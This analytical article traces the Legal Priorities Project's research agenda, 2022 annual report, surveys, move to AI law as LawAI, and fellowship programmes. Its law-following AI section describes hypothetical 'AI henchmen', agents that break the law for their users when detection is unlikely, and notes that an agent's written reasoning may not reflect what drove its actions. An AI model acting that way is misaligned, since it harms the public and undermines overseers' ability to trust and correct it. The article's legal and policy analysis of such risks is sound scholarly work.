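# The Legal Priorities Project's annual reports and its narrowing to AI law

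## What the Legal Priorities Project was and what it published about itself

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) was a small research group, started at Harvard Law School, that tried to identify which legal research would do most to protect future generations and to carry out some of it. It later narrowed its work to artificial intelligence and now operates as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with hubs in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the group looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most pressing legal problem of the time, and saw that few people were doing rigorous legal research on it.

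LPP came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Riley Harris, who summarised LPP's research for the EA Forum (the movement's online discussion site), gave the usual reason, which is that a predictable improvement to the future could affect billions or trillions of lives. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martínez and Winter, 2022) used "legal longtermism" for the family of views that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future.

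LPP adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This definition includes disasters that people survive. LPP's researchers thought a surveillance state could qualify if it used AI to keep its subjects permanently at a very low level of welfare.

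The FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, had given LPP nearly $1.2 million by July 2022, according to an earlier version of the EA Forum wiki entry *Institute for Law and AI*. The fund ended when the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

### Founders and dates

The founding team had four members. Christoph Winter, who led it, taught law at ITAM, a private university in Mexico City, and held a visiting post at Harvard. He now directs LawAI and is an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge. Eric Martínez was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has since moved to the University of Chicago. Cullen O'Keefe worked at the AI company OpenAI and is now LawAI's director of research. Jonas Schuett, who now goes by Jonas Freund, was at Goethe University Frankfurt and later joined the Centre for the Governance of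 AI, a research organisation.

Accounts differ on when the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) was founded. Its launch post of 30 August 2020 traces the idea to autumn 2018 and the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. LawAI dates its roots at the law school to 2019, LPP's 2022 annual report refers to an "inception in late 2019", and the EA Forum's entry gives 2020. These dates are compatible if each refers to a different event. Before the launch post, the team had already raised two rounds of funding from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, registered as a non-profit, held a seminar at Harvard and run a first summer fellowship, so work must have started well before the public launch.

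At the launch, the founders stated a broad mission of legal research on "the world's most pressing problems". They left open which problems those were, and their answer at the time was future generations. The team named four starting areas: advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions and their decision-making. When a reader asked about nuclear war, LPP replied that it was considering the subject but that nuclear security might be less neglected than the other areas.

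### The research agenda of January 2021

Winter, Schuett and eight colleagues turned this into a research agenda, *Legal Priorities Research*. In November 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a webinar on AI and biosecurity. The briefing packet, *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), included the agenda's introduction and its chapters on AI and biological risk.

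The introduction argues from history that each generation has tended to inherit better conditions than the one before, but that technology has now created dangers that could end the succession of generations. Its example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which was under way at the time of writing. Scientists had read the virus's genome within days and soon had a vaccine, yet most national and international institutions failed to control its spread. Worse pandemics are possible. Future people have the most at stake in preventing them, but present political and economic systems do not represent their interests. The introduction concludes that the situation "calls for fundamental legal change".

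To argue from that conclusion that legal scholars should rank their research questions, the authors needed a further premise, that some risks and opportunities are much greater than others, so the choice of project largely determines how much good the research can do. They also held that legal scholarship had neglected this kind of ranking. In *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Winter pointed out that a reader can accept the premise without being a longtermist. Scholars with other values could rank differently, he said, provided they were open about their assumptions. He added that the aim was to find the largest problems in the world and use law to address them, rather than to find the largest problems within law.

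The clearest example of how the group chose projects is an early discussion paper, *Legal Research Priorities in Climate Change*, by Condon, Winter and Schuett. They first asked whether a problem is important, tractable and neglected, meaning that it is large, that work on it can make progress, and that few people are doing that work. They then asked whether legal research on it could affect the far future by lowering the risk of human extinction, changing the long-run course of civilisation or speeding up progress. They added ten secondary considerations, including that a project should lead to concrete solutions, avoid locking in a view that may prove mistaken, and not depend on one jurisdiction. LPP's later interest in US law was in tension with this last preference.

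Climate law did well on every criterion. The authors judged it more neglected than climate science in many respects, with little work on tax law beyond carbon and fuel taxes, and they listed research questions. Yet climate change, one of the four areas at the launch, was not among the areas in the January 2021 agenda. The paper was a trial run, and its authors meant to refine the criteria afterwards. Still, with so many criteria, it seems easier to defend a field than to choose between fields. One criterion favors exploratory questions when uncertainty is high, and another favors concrete questions when urgency is high. The authors thought uncertainty and urgency were both high for climate change, AI and pandemics, so the advice for those fields is to pursue both kinds of question.

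The agenda gave full chapters to four subjects:

- artificial intelligence;
- synthetic biology and biological risk;
- institutional design;
- meta-research, meaning research on how legal scholars should set priorities, for example whether to work on national, comparative or international law.

Two more areas, space governance and animal law, met the criteria but needed further study before they could be properly compared with the rest. Climate change returned in the 2022 annual report, which lists a new chapter by Daniel Bertram on its extreme forms.

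AI was thus first in the list two years before LPP decided to concentrate on it. The AI chapter reports "surprisingly little legal research" on AI's long-term implications. It divides the existential dangers into accidents, deliberate misuse and structural risks, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, but advises readers not to rely on the exact number. Most of the chapter consists of open questions, such as whether strict European rules would spread to other countries or countries would compete to have the weakest ones, and whether a state could restrict dangerous scientific knowledge without breaching its constitution.

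Another question was whether existing criminal law already punishes people who raise the risk of an AI catastrophe. Winter used arson as a comparison in the podcast interview. Some legal systems punish an arsonist more heavily if somebody was in the house, even if that person escaped unhurt, and may punish the creation of a danger even if the house turned out to be empty. The same reasoning might apply to a developer who builds a very powerful AI system without making sure that it won't go badly wrong. Winter complained more generally that people discuss new rules for a technology before checking what existing law requires.

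### The survey of legal academics

LPP's main study of 2021 was an opinion survey by Martínez and Winter of 516 legal academics at leading English-speaking universities around the world, nearly nine in ten of them professors. In the central questions, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of different groups and how much it should. The groups included people alive now, people living at several points in the future, animals, the environment and people outside the country.

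Respondents wanted the law to protect people living more than 100 years from now roughly three times as much as they thought it does. That would give those people about as much protection as respondents thought living people receive today. Respondents also wanted more protection for living people, animals and foreigners, but the gap between the protection they wanted and the protection they thought existed was widest for the far future. In a companion survey of more than 1,000 US adults, Martínez and Winter found much the same pattern among people without legal expertise.

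The researchers also asked whether law can influence the distant future, and 74.5% of respondents agreed that there are feasible and predictable legal ways to do so at least 100 years out. For 1,000 years out, 40.9% agreed, which was still more than disagreed. The researchers also asked about standing, the right to bring a case to court. No court has ever granted standing to future generations, and in the United States a claimant must have suffered harm or face immediate danger. Harris reported that over two-thirds of respondents still saw some legal basis for people of the next 100 years to sue in at least some cases, and more than half said the same of people living later than that.

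Martínez and Winter concluded that legal longtermism is common sense and even "a democratic mandate", but their data support a weaker claim. A respondent gives nothing up by moving a slider from 30 to 90, and the same people also wanted more protection for the living, so the answers do not show whose interests they would cut back when interests conflict. Four in five respondents were at least somewhat liberal, though this may matter less than one would expect, since the researchers found the same broad pattern among conservatives. Only 5.2% of respondents came from Africa and 9.3% from Asia.

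The inconsistency of some answers is a harder problem. About 41% of respondents thought law in general could help people in the very distant future, but 55% thought environmental law could, even though environmental law is part of law. Winter suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story likelier than the general claim that contains it. Harris thought the result showed that experts underrate law when asked about it in the abstract. Under either explanation, the percentages depend a good deal on wording, and legal training doesn't give anyone special skill at forecasting a century ahead.

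A pseudonymous reader of Verfassungsblog, the constitutional law site where Martínez and Winter published their argument, objected to the whole enterprise. The reader argued that a legislator who cannot say what would count as failing to secure the future can only write mission statements, which courts can barely apply, and cited the German constitution's article on future generations as an example. Winter had conceded in the podcast interview that constitutional promises can be empty, noting that Nigeria and South Sudan wrote funds for future generations into their constitutions and never set them up. But he named Germany and Brazil as places where provisions that grew out of environmental rights offer the strongest protection in practice.

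The survey also found that respondents were least confident that the law could help with risks from artificial intelligence, at 56%, against 84% for climate change. Winter's explanation was that people know far more about limiting climate change than about making advanced AI systems act on human values. LPP later dropped climate change and kept AI. The survey doesn't support that choice, but it doesn't strictly conflict with it either, because more research may be worth having on a subject where experts doubt what the law can achieve.

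### Which annual reports exist

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) posted one annual report on the EA Forum, on 2 May 2023, covering 2022. It also prepared a longer private version with "additional confidential updates" for major donors and close collaborators. Neither the forum's collection of posts about LPP nor LPP's own forum account lists another annual report. The newest post in the collection dates from February 2024, which is too early to show whether LawAI later reviewed 2023 or 2024. The absence of a 2021 report is clearer, but LPP may have written one without posting it on the forum.

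For 2021, the public record on the forum consists of the agenda, a set of working papers announced that October, and retrospectives such as a March 2023 post on LPP's efforts to bring people into the field. After 2022, it consists mainly of research reports and calls for fellowship applications. The 2022 report is the only detailed self-assessment among these posts, so readers cannot use them to compare its judgements with equivalent ones for the year before or after.

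The report begins with a summary and an account of the team, then covers research and field building, which is LPP's term for the events and fellowships meant to draw newcomers in. Each of these parts lists output, followed by an "overall assessment". The lists are specific enough to check, with titles, authors and application numbers, but the assessments are harder to verify. LPP rated its research output relative to staff as "high to very high" and well above that of typical academic groups of its size, but it based the comparison on the team's own experience and gave no figures for any other group. The people it thanked for reviewing drafts were staff, board members and contributors to the agenda.

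The next section covers issues and mistakes. LPP admitted that discussions of its theory of change (its account of how its research was supposed to reduce risk) had dragged on for months, which sometimes left staff unsure how their own goals fitted the organisation's. It had also repeatedly postponed an updated research agenda, and had hired two part-time employees and let them go shortly afterwards. These admissions were mostly about hiring, timing and capacity. LPP came closest to doubting a choice of subject when it said that its conference on longtermism and law might have been too broad, and that later events could take up narrower questions such as the regulation of catastrophic risks from large language models.

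The last main part sets out priorities for 2023, gives reasons for each change of direction, and ends with an appeal for donations. Because LPP published the report in May 2023, it could take account of events after 2022, including the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 that March. The plans therefore reflect what its staff thought that spring, which may differ from what they thought while doing the 2022 work.

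## Research in 2022 and the decision to concentrate on AI

In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) still worked on a wide range of subjects, with a research staff of only 3.6 full-time equivalents. During the year, journals and book editors accepted seven of the group's peer-reviewed papers (two articles and five book chapters), and three more were under review. LPP also added seven papers to its working paper series, bringing the total to 18, and published six shorter pieces online. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher who joined that year, signed a book contract with Oxford University Press.

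These totals slightly overstate LPP's output for the year, and LPP gave no outside figures for comparison. Of the seven accepted papers, one dates mainly from 2021, and Maas had done most of the work on two others before he joined. The seven working papers appear to include three winning entries from LPP's writing competition. Academic publishing is slow, so every research group's annual count includes older work, but excluding the three older papers here lowers the number of accepted papers per full-time researcher from about two to about one.

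The count, however, leaves out LPP's unpublished work. Laurens Prins interviewed biosecurity experts about how law could reduce the risk of catastrophic pandemics, and used the interviews to list risk factors, ten intermediate objectives and the people or bodies who would have to act. He then asked experts in science, public health, law and grantmaking to rank them. José Jaime Villalobos finished an internal report on impact litigation, which is the use of court cases to change law or policy. LPP also did unpublished research for several policy efforts, including the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, a document that collects states' existing duties towards people not yet born.

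LPP planned to publish its reports on priorities in AI and biosecurity in the second quarter of 2023, but the later posts on its forum account include no biosecurity report. Biosecurity was the obvious alternative to AI as a focus for the group, so readers would want to see how the two compared.

### The reasons for changing course

LPP gave five reasons for moving towards AI:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, now seemed likely to arrive much sooner than LPP had assumed.
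- ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and GPT-4 had led legal scholars and policymakers to take AI seriously.
- Researchers increasingly agreed on measures that would reduce AI risk, such as safety evaluations and compute governance (regulating AI through the specialised hardware it needs).
- Since the collapse of FTX, academics and policymakers had become more wary of work that openly promoted longtermism.
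- LPP thought it had already made much of the case for protecting future generations in general, and expected further research on the subject to add less.

Shorter timelines are a straightforward reason to hurry. LPP admitted that it had not anticipated them when it was preparing its research agenda two and a half years earlier. An unreceptive audience after FTX is a good reason to stop campaigning for longtermism, or to describe the same research in other words, but it isn't evidence that AI is more dangerous than pandemics.

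LPP had always favored neglected problems, and the new attention to AI made it a less neglected one. LPP answered that some of the newly interested lawmakers would recognise AI's power without taking alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) seriously. These lawmakers might lock in hazardous policies, so legal work to prevent this had become more valuable. This is plausible, though the same argument would have favored pandemic law in 2020. None of the five reasons includes a direct comparison between AI and another catastrophic risk.

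### What was to grow and what was to shrink

LPP said it would give existential risk more weight relative to other ways of improving the long-term future, and AI more weight relative to other existential risks. It wanted to shift its AI work from theoretical governance research toward specific legal advice that people could use soon. It also planned more reports and primers, which are quicker to produce than journal articles and easier to tailor to a particular decision-maker.

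LPP also planned to expand its work on US law. It reasoned that if transformative AI came soon, an American company would probably build it, so American rules would matter most. The topics it named included compute governance, free speech rights under the First Amendment, and Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Another was the major questions doctrine, under which US courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a major issue. LPP said it would keep working on international law and the law of other countries where this could influence AI development.

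LPP planned to "somewhat" reduce research meant partly to build the field, such as the surveys of law professors, and to start no major new projects on general legal protection for future generations. It did not say it would give up biosecurity, and its list of continuing projects still included Prins's report.

The Institute for Law & AI now explains its narrower focus by saying that AI proved to be the most pressing problem. This simpler account leaves out the FTX crisis, the role that wariness of longtermism played, and the fact that the change began as a shift in emphasis. It also relies on AI law being neglected, whereas in 2023 LPP had stressed how much attention AI was getting. The two accounts can both be true, since many people may talk about AI while few do careful legal work on it.

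### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

LPP also proposed a new way of judging laws. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis, which subtracts a law's expected costs from its expected gains. LPP suggested that for laws bearing on existential risk, one item may outweigh all the others. Its Most Important Case Hypothesis is that most of a law's net effect on society may depend on how well it handles a few extremely important cases, rather than the average case. A "case" here means a scenario, such as the release of a dangerous AI system, and need not involve a court.

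If the hypothesis is right, an analyst can ignore most of a law's effects and ask how much the law changes the probability of the worst scenario. LPP wanted to work with forecasters to estimate those changes.

Suppose, for example, that Law A brings ordinary benefits worth $2 billion, while Law B costs $1 billion but cuts the chance of a $100 trillion loss by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. That cut is worth $10 billion on average, so Law B has a net benefit of $9 billion and is clearly better. But if forecasters overestimated the cut tenfold, it is really one in 100,000 and worth $1 billion. Law B then only breaks even, and Law A is better by $2 billion.

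The ranking changes well before that point. Law B needs a benefit of $3 billion to match Law A, so an overestimate of a little more than three times is enough to reverse the choice. Errors of that size are easy to make when forecasting an event that has never happened, because there are no past cases to check the forecast against. A strict law that was expected to help could even do harm, for instance by driving developers to a country with weaker rules.

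With the lower estimate, the benefit from avoiding disaster is no larger than Law B's ordinary cost, so the extreme case no longer dominates the calculation. Whether the hypothesis holds for a given law therefore depends on the same uncertain estimate that an analyst would rely on to apply it. The hypothesis is still a useful reminder to look at rare disasters, which a review of typical cases would miss, but it is much less useful for choosing between two laws when the answer depends on a very small probability.

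LPP recognized part of this problem. It called such forecasting "by no means an easy task", said the hypothesis might fail, and expected to spend most of its research time on more traditional legal analysis. It also had an experiment under way that could provide some firmer evidence, in which Eric Martínez, Christoph Winter and Piotr Bystranowski were giving real judges the same cases about catastrophic risk but varying the law each group had to apply. Such a study can show which legal wording leads judges to intervene, but forecasters would still have to estimate how much their intervention would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

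The hypothesis does not appear in LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, which offers a different response to uncertainty called "radical optionality". This means giving governments the information, staff and legal powers now to act later, even though nobody yet knows exactly which rules they will need. Forecasts can then be less precise, but someone must still judge which powers are worth having and how officials might misuse them.

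### From the plan to three research teams

LPP's first large publications after the change matched the plan's subject and format, but not its purpose. In September 2023 it released a review of proposals for new international bodies. LPP's *International AI institutions* summarises the review, which sorts 47 proposals into seven models, from scientific panels that build consensus to bodies that enforce restrictions or respond to emergencies. Maas then announced three more reports, totalling 283 pages, in *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance*. One examined 55 analogies for AI and how they influence policy, another collected 101 definitions of 69 terms, and the last surveyed the whole field of advanced AI governance.

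These reports were about AI, as promised, but they were literature reviews, useful mainly to other researchers, and did little for the plan to give specific advice on US law. That advice came later. According to a LawAI memorandum that appears alongside LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a strong system for tracking and licensing the most advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation, but a government might achieve some of the same goals with its existing powers. Other papers from 2024 and 2025, listed on LawAI's *Prof Christoph Winter* page, cover the legal definition of a "frontier model" and compute thresholds, which are rules that apply once a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power.

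By 2025 LawAI had three research teams. The US Law and Policy team came closest to what LPP had planned in 2023. It works on regulators' powers, compute, and liability and insurance. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, the team argued that the proposal had serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate can put in a budget bill. LawAI also briefed congressional staff, and later questioned the legal basis of a leaked executive order against state AI laws.

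The EU Law team departed further from the 2023 plan, which had shifted the research focus towards the United States. The team studies the EU's AI Act, especially its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. LawAI says Winter advised the European AI Office on legal aspects of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice while experts were drafting its Safety and Security chapter. His profile at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy also lists him as an adviser to the office.

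The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only that chapter. Advising on the code gave Winter a route to influence that few legal academics have. But thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and outsiders cannot trace particular provisions to his advice.

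LawAI's third team, Legal Frontiers, develops legal ideas for problems that more capable AI may cause. In 2023, LPP wanted to do less of this kind of theoretical work, but LawAI now treats it as a complement to the other two teams' work, and it has produced the organisation's most ambitious proposal.

### Law-following AI

The proposal began outside LPP's research programme. Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI and a member of LPP's board, first set it out in a personal capacity in a series of forum posts, *Law-Following AI*. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) presented the full version in a law review article, also titled *Law-Following AI*. They argue that developers should have to design AI agents for high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse to break the law even when the people the agents work for tell them to.

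The article defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. Many crimes can be committed using only a computer. An agent whose only aim is to serve its user will commit such crimes whenever they help the user and the risk of getting caught is low. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen" and expect some buyers to want them.

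The usual legal remedy is to hold the user or developer liable after an AI agent breaks the law. This works badly against governments, because officials often have immunity and a president can pardon crimes. A human official may also refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, but loyal software may have neither. A government staffed largely by AI henchmen would therefore lose an ordinary protection against tyranny. The paper calls for proof that an agent follows the law before anyone may deploy it in such settings.

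Earlier scholars mostly imagined that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language. The law could then place duties directly on an AI agent without giving it the rights of a legal person. They compare the agent to a knife. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell it was about to kill someone and pull back its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

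The authors care most that agents obey constitutional law, the core of criminal law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for harm). They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they leave open how much legal risk an agent may take. They also concede that testing agents before deployment might slow a government's adoption of AI, and they consider this perhaps the most significant objection.

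A more basic objection is that most crimes require a state of mind, such as knowledge or purpose, which critics doubt an AI system has. If it has none, it cannot break those laws, and a duty to follow them means little. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may consist largely of a disposition to pursue some outcome, which a machine can have without any inner experience. They add that courts cannot look inside human minds either, so they infer intent from evidence. For an AI agent, that evidence could include its instructions, its training and any written record of its reasoning.

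The reply works better for some mental states than for others. A court can establish what information an agent received and treat the agent as knowing it. Negligence is harder because it depends on what a reasonable actor would have done, and it isn't obvious whether that actor should be a reasonable person or a reasonable machine. An agent's written reasoning is good evidence only if it reflects what produced the action. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) likewise holds that concepts such as intent do not apply to AI in any simple way, and that legislatures may have to amend the law.

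LawAI tested the idea on more than forty scholars at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Some thought the proposal would draw attention away from developers. Others doubted that an agent could have duties but no rights, since a fair hearing on whether it broke the law might require a right to counsel or to appeal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues accept the second criticism in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) and say that future work should explore which rights agents need. This is a real change to the original scheme, though they still expect agents to need far fewer rights than most legal persons.

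Winter had already recommended the idea to a committee of the European Parliament in July 2025, according to LawAI's *Christoph Winter’s remarks to the European Parliament on AI Agents and Democracy* (2025).

### The subjects that disappeared

All the workstreams on LawAI's *Research* page concern AI. The page no longer includes biosecurity, climate change, animal law, space governance, the general protection of future generations, or the opinion surveys that made up much of LPP's early published work. Prins, who led the biosecurity research, is not on the 2025 staff list.

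For future generations, this outcome follows from what LPP announced in 2023. For biosecurity, it goes further than the announcement, and LawAI has publicly explained only that AI came to seem more important. LawAI still works on institutional design, one of the four main subjects of the 2021 agenda, but now asks what powers regulators should have and what international bodies the world needs only in relation to AI.

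## Fellowships, summer institutes and prizes

LPP decided to do less of the research that was partly intended to build its field, but it said its programmes for newcomers would continue. By then it had run two summer fellowships, a one-week institute, a conference and a writing competition.

### How the programmes worked

The oldest programme was the Summer Research Fellowship, which began in 2020, before the Legal Priorities Project's (LPP) public launch. Law students, doctoral candidates and postdocs spent 8 to 10 weeks on a legal research project under a more senior researcher. LPP counted 72 applicants for 6 places in 2020 and 148 applicants for 15 places in 2021. Most fellows worked on topics they had proposed. In 2021 these included the role of competition agencies in regulating AI and legal responses to extreme climate change.

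Applications doubled between the two years, but the share from the world's top 20 law schools fell from 63% to 24%, or from about 45 people to about 36. All of the growth therefore came from other applicants.

The Legal Priorities Summer Institute was shorter and more introductory. It brought law and policy students and people early in their careers to Oxford for a week in September 2022. They heard talks on AI governance, catastrophic climate change and using lawsuits to reduce biological risk, and an adviser from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ran a workshop. LPP received 473 applications and admitted 35 people from 18 countries.

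In June 2022 LPP also held a conference, the Multidisciplinary Forum on Longtermism and the Law, with Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg, who had been a fellow the year before. This event was for researchers and was much easier to get into. LPP admitted 29 of the 67 applicants. Some of those admitted later published their contributions on Verfassungsblog.

The writing competition, open only to US residents, was for papers on how cost-benefit analysis could better account for existential and catastrophic risks. The Legal Priorities Project told forum readers that it had singled out Circular A-4, the federal guidance on such analysis, because a recent executive order had named it as a candidate for revision. Six papers won prizes of $2,500 to $30,000. The judges included two law professors and a retired economist from the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

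Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former LPP fellow, won first prize. LPP staff did not judge the entries, which were anonymous. (LPP dates his fellowship to 2021 in its annual report and to 2020 in its overview of the programmes.)

The cheapest programme was a set of student reading groups at ITAM, where Winter taught. LPP paid the organisers of four groups about $1,500 each.

### Who got into the Summer Institute

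The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) created the institute to reach a larger audience with less previous exposure to its way of choosing legal problems. LPP reported that 402 of the 473 applicants (85%) were new to longtermism or had very little previous exposure to it. Only 14 of the 35 participants were newcomers by the same measure.

About 3.5% of the newcomers therefore got a place, compared with 21 of the other 71 applicants (about 30%). Applicants who already knew the ideas were more than eight times as likely to get in. If LPP had drawn names at random, about 30 of the 35 participants would have been newcomers.

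This doesn't prove that LPP favored people who already agreed with it. Applicants who have read about a subject tend to write better applications, and some newcomers may have applied without much interest. LPP may also have wanted a mixed group, since its call for applications invited people "at all levels of familiarity with longtermism". The 21 others could still have learned a lot, since someone who knew about longtermism from a student group might never have thought about what law could do for it.

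Even so, the institute was the programme LPP had designed to widen its pool, and 60% of its places went to people who already knew about longtermism. This matters because LPP was struggling to hire. It said its main bottleneck in research was a shortage of senior legal scholars familiar with longtermism or existential risk. It also said it could offer little to many well-qualified applicants because they were too new to its priorities. Admitting people who already know the ideas helps to fill jobs soon but does less to ease that shortage later.

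LPP also reported that 113 applicants, or 24%, came from the world's top five law schools. Of these, 94 were from Oxford, where the institute took place, and only 19 were from the other four, so the figure is better evidence of local publicity than of worldwide prestige.

### Evidence that the programmes worked

Participants gave the institute an average of 9.1 out of 10 and the Hamburg forum 8.9 when asked how likely they were to recommend them to a colleague with similar interests. The 2020 fellows gave 7 out of 7 on a similar question, though there were only six of them. These ratings can help an organiser decide whether to repeat an event, but participants would probably rate a pleasant week in Oxford highly even if it didn't change their plans.

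LPP followed up with participants four months after the institute and eight months after the forum. One institute participant had turned down a job at a corporate law firm and was looking for policy work. Another had joined a project on biological policy, and a third had mostly met potential collaborators. One group from the forum reported that feedback had improved their paper on human rights and AI safety, which a journal had since accepted. A researcher finishing a doctorate had added some ideas from the forum but had not fundamentally changed direction.

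These answers are concrete, and not all of them are flattering. But LPP asked only for *positive* outcomes that people could trace to the event, and it published a selection of seven answers from the institute and six from the forum. It did not report how many people replied. It also had no comparison group, although it could have used the 438 applicants the institute rejected. If rejected applicants with similar backgrounds had moved into policy work just as often, the institute would deserve little credit for those moves. LPP admitted that it had lacked the staff to follow up properly with participants or other applicants.

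The named careers are better evidence, because readers can check them. LPP lists a later achievement for nine of the 21 fellows from 2020 and 2021, which is a high proportion. For example, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos joined its research staff, and Cecil Abungu became an affiliate and later started a fellowship for students in Nairobi. But for eight of the nine, the achievement was at least partly with LPP: a job, an affiliation, a joint study, a chapter of its agenda, its own prize or the Hamburg forum. The exception is Colin Bradley. Leading US law reviews accepted two papers from his fellowship, including one on how to count population when drawing electoral districts.

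The fellowship seems to have worked well for recruitment. In early 2022 LPP advertised four senior research positions, received 79 applications and hired one person, Maas, who had been a fellow the summer before. However, Maas had already written a doctoral thesis on AI governance, so his interest in the subject did not come from the fellowship.

Janna Tay is perhaps the strongest example in the institute's favour. One participant reported starting a working group on law and AI, and LPP elsewhere names Tay as the organiser of such a group. Tay, previously a lawyer in private practice, later became a research manager at LawAI and co-wrote the article on law-following AI. Other former staff and participants went to the Centre for the Governance of AI or to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism.

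Most of these people found work inside a fairly small network. There is a little evidence that the reading groups reached outsiders, since at least two organisers who had not known about longtermism later did paid effective altruism work in Latin America. Two people are too few to support a general conclusion, but the four groups together cost only about $6,000.

### Late money and the pause of September 2022

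Several of the problems in 2022 came from haste. Funding for the institute arrived only in late April. Jurczyk (2022) published the first call, *Announcing the Legal Priorities Summer Institute! (Apply by June 17)*, on 26 May. This gave applicants about three weeks, which LPP later extended by a week. LPP also feared that problems with timing and coordination would give its writing competition less impact than it had hoped. It had the money to invite more people to the institute, but lacked the staff and a large enough venue.

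After September 2022, LPP paused the rest of its outreach and field building because it did not have the staff. The equivalent of 1.1 full-time employees had been running all the events. LPP had hired Mackenzie Arnold that year to head strategy and community building, but by the time of the annual report he was away on a judicial clerkship. LPP's overview also lists no summer research fellowship for 2022.

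LPP attributed this cutback to limited capacity, not to its change of subject. The pause had already begun when FTX collapsed in November, so the collapse did not trigger it. LPP made hiring for these programmes a priority for early 2023 and hoped to run at least one of them that year. It planned to keep the institute at about 35 people and perhaps expand it to 100 in 2024. The fellowship would shrink to 5 to 10 people so that staff could supervise each fellow more closely.

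### The fellowship becomes an AI programme

In 2021, fellows ran weekly discussion groups on subjects as varied as biological risk and space governance. When the fellowship returned in the summer of 2023, it was a programme on law and AI. The call, Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023), offered $10,000 for 8 to 12 weeks of remote work between July and October. Fellows would choose from a list of topics that included liability for AI harms, free speech objections to regulation, and the existing powers of US agencies. LPP would consider a project on another existential risk only "in exceptional cases". The LawAI call for 2024 dropped that exception and asked that any topic a candidate proposed deal with risks from transformative AI.

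A reader objected on the forum that students at good law schools would have settled their summer plans long before the July deadline. LPP agreed, but explained that the funder would pay only if suitable applicants turned up, so a late announcement risked little more than the time spent on advertising. The fellowship then drew 864 applications, which LPP hoped would help it secure funding earlier in future. Only 122, or 14%, came from the United States, although LPP was turning towards US law.

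Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended a $75,000 grant for the Law & AI fellowship. If that was the whole budget and all of it went on stipends, it would have paid for seven fellows, within the planned 5 to 10, and fewer than one in a hundred applicants would have got a place.

| Programme | Applications | Places | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship, 2020 | 72 | 6 | 8% |
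| Research fellowship, 2021 | 148 | 15 | 10% |
| Hamburg forum, 2022 | 67 | 29 | 43% |
| Summer Institute, 2022 | 473 | 35 | 7% |
| Law & AI fellowship, 2023 | 864 | 5 to 10 planned | about 1% |
| Law & AI fellowship, 2024 | 638 | not stated | unknown |
| Summer fellowship, 2025 | 4,971 | not stated | unknown |

LawAI describes its 2025 growth in applications in two ways that are easy to confuse. It received 6,089 fellowship applications that year against 638 in 2024, and calls this "9.5x", which is about the ratio of the two totals. For the summer programme alone it reports 4,971 applications, "a 6.8x increase". That total is 7.8 times 638, and one gets 6.8 only if one subtracts 638 from 4,971 before dividing by 638.

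The two totals also cover different programmes. The other 1,118 applications were presumably for the first winter fellowship, since LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship (US Law & Policy)* gives a deadline of October 2025. The 9.5-fold increase therefore compares two programmes with one, and the 7.8-fold increase is the fairer figure. Even that is measured from a low base, because applications had fallen by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024. Summer fellowship applications still grew a little less than sixfold in the two years from 2023.

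Part of the rise in applications may be due to better pay and an easier application process. LawAI's *Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2025* offered $1,500 a week in the US track, or $12,000 to $18,000 in total, plus a paid week in Washington. The first stage of the application took about 15 minutes, and candidates needed no experience in AI research. Applications can also outnumber applicants, because LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships* currently requires a separate application for each of its three tracks (US law, EU law and Legal Frontiers).

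LawAI does not state the number of places in its 2025 report or in its calls for 2024 and 2025, so outsiders cannot work out how selective the fellowship has become. Even 50 summer places in 2025 would have meant an admission rate of about 1%. Yet LawAI seems to think it is still missing good candidates, since its referral programme for the 2027 fellowships offers $1,000.

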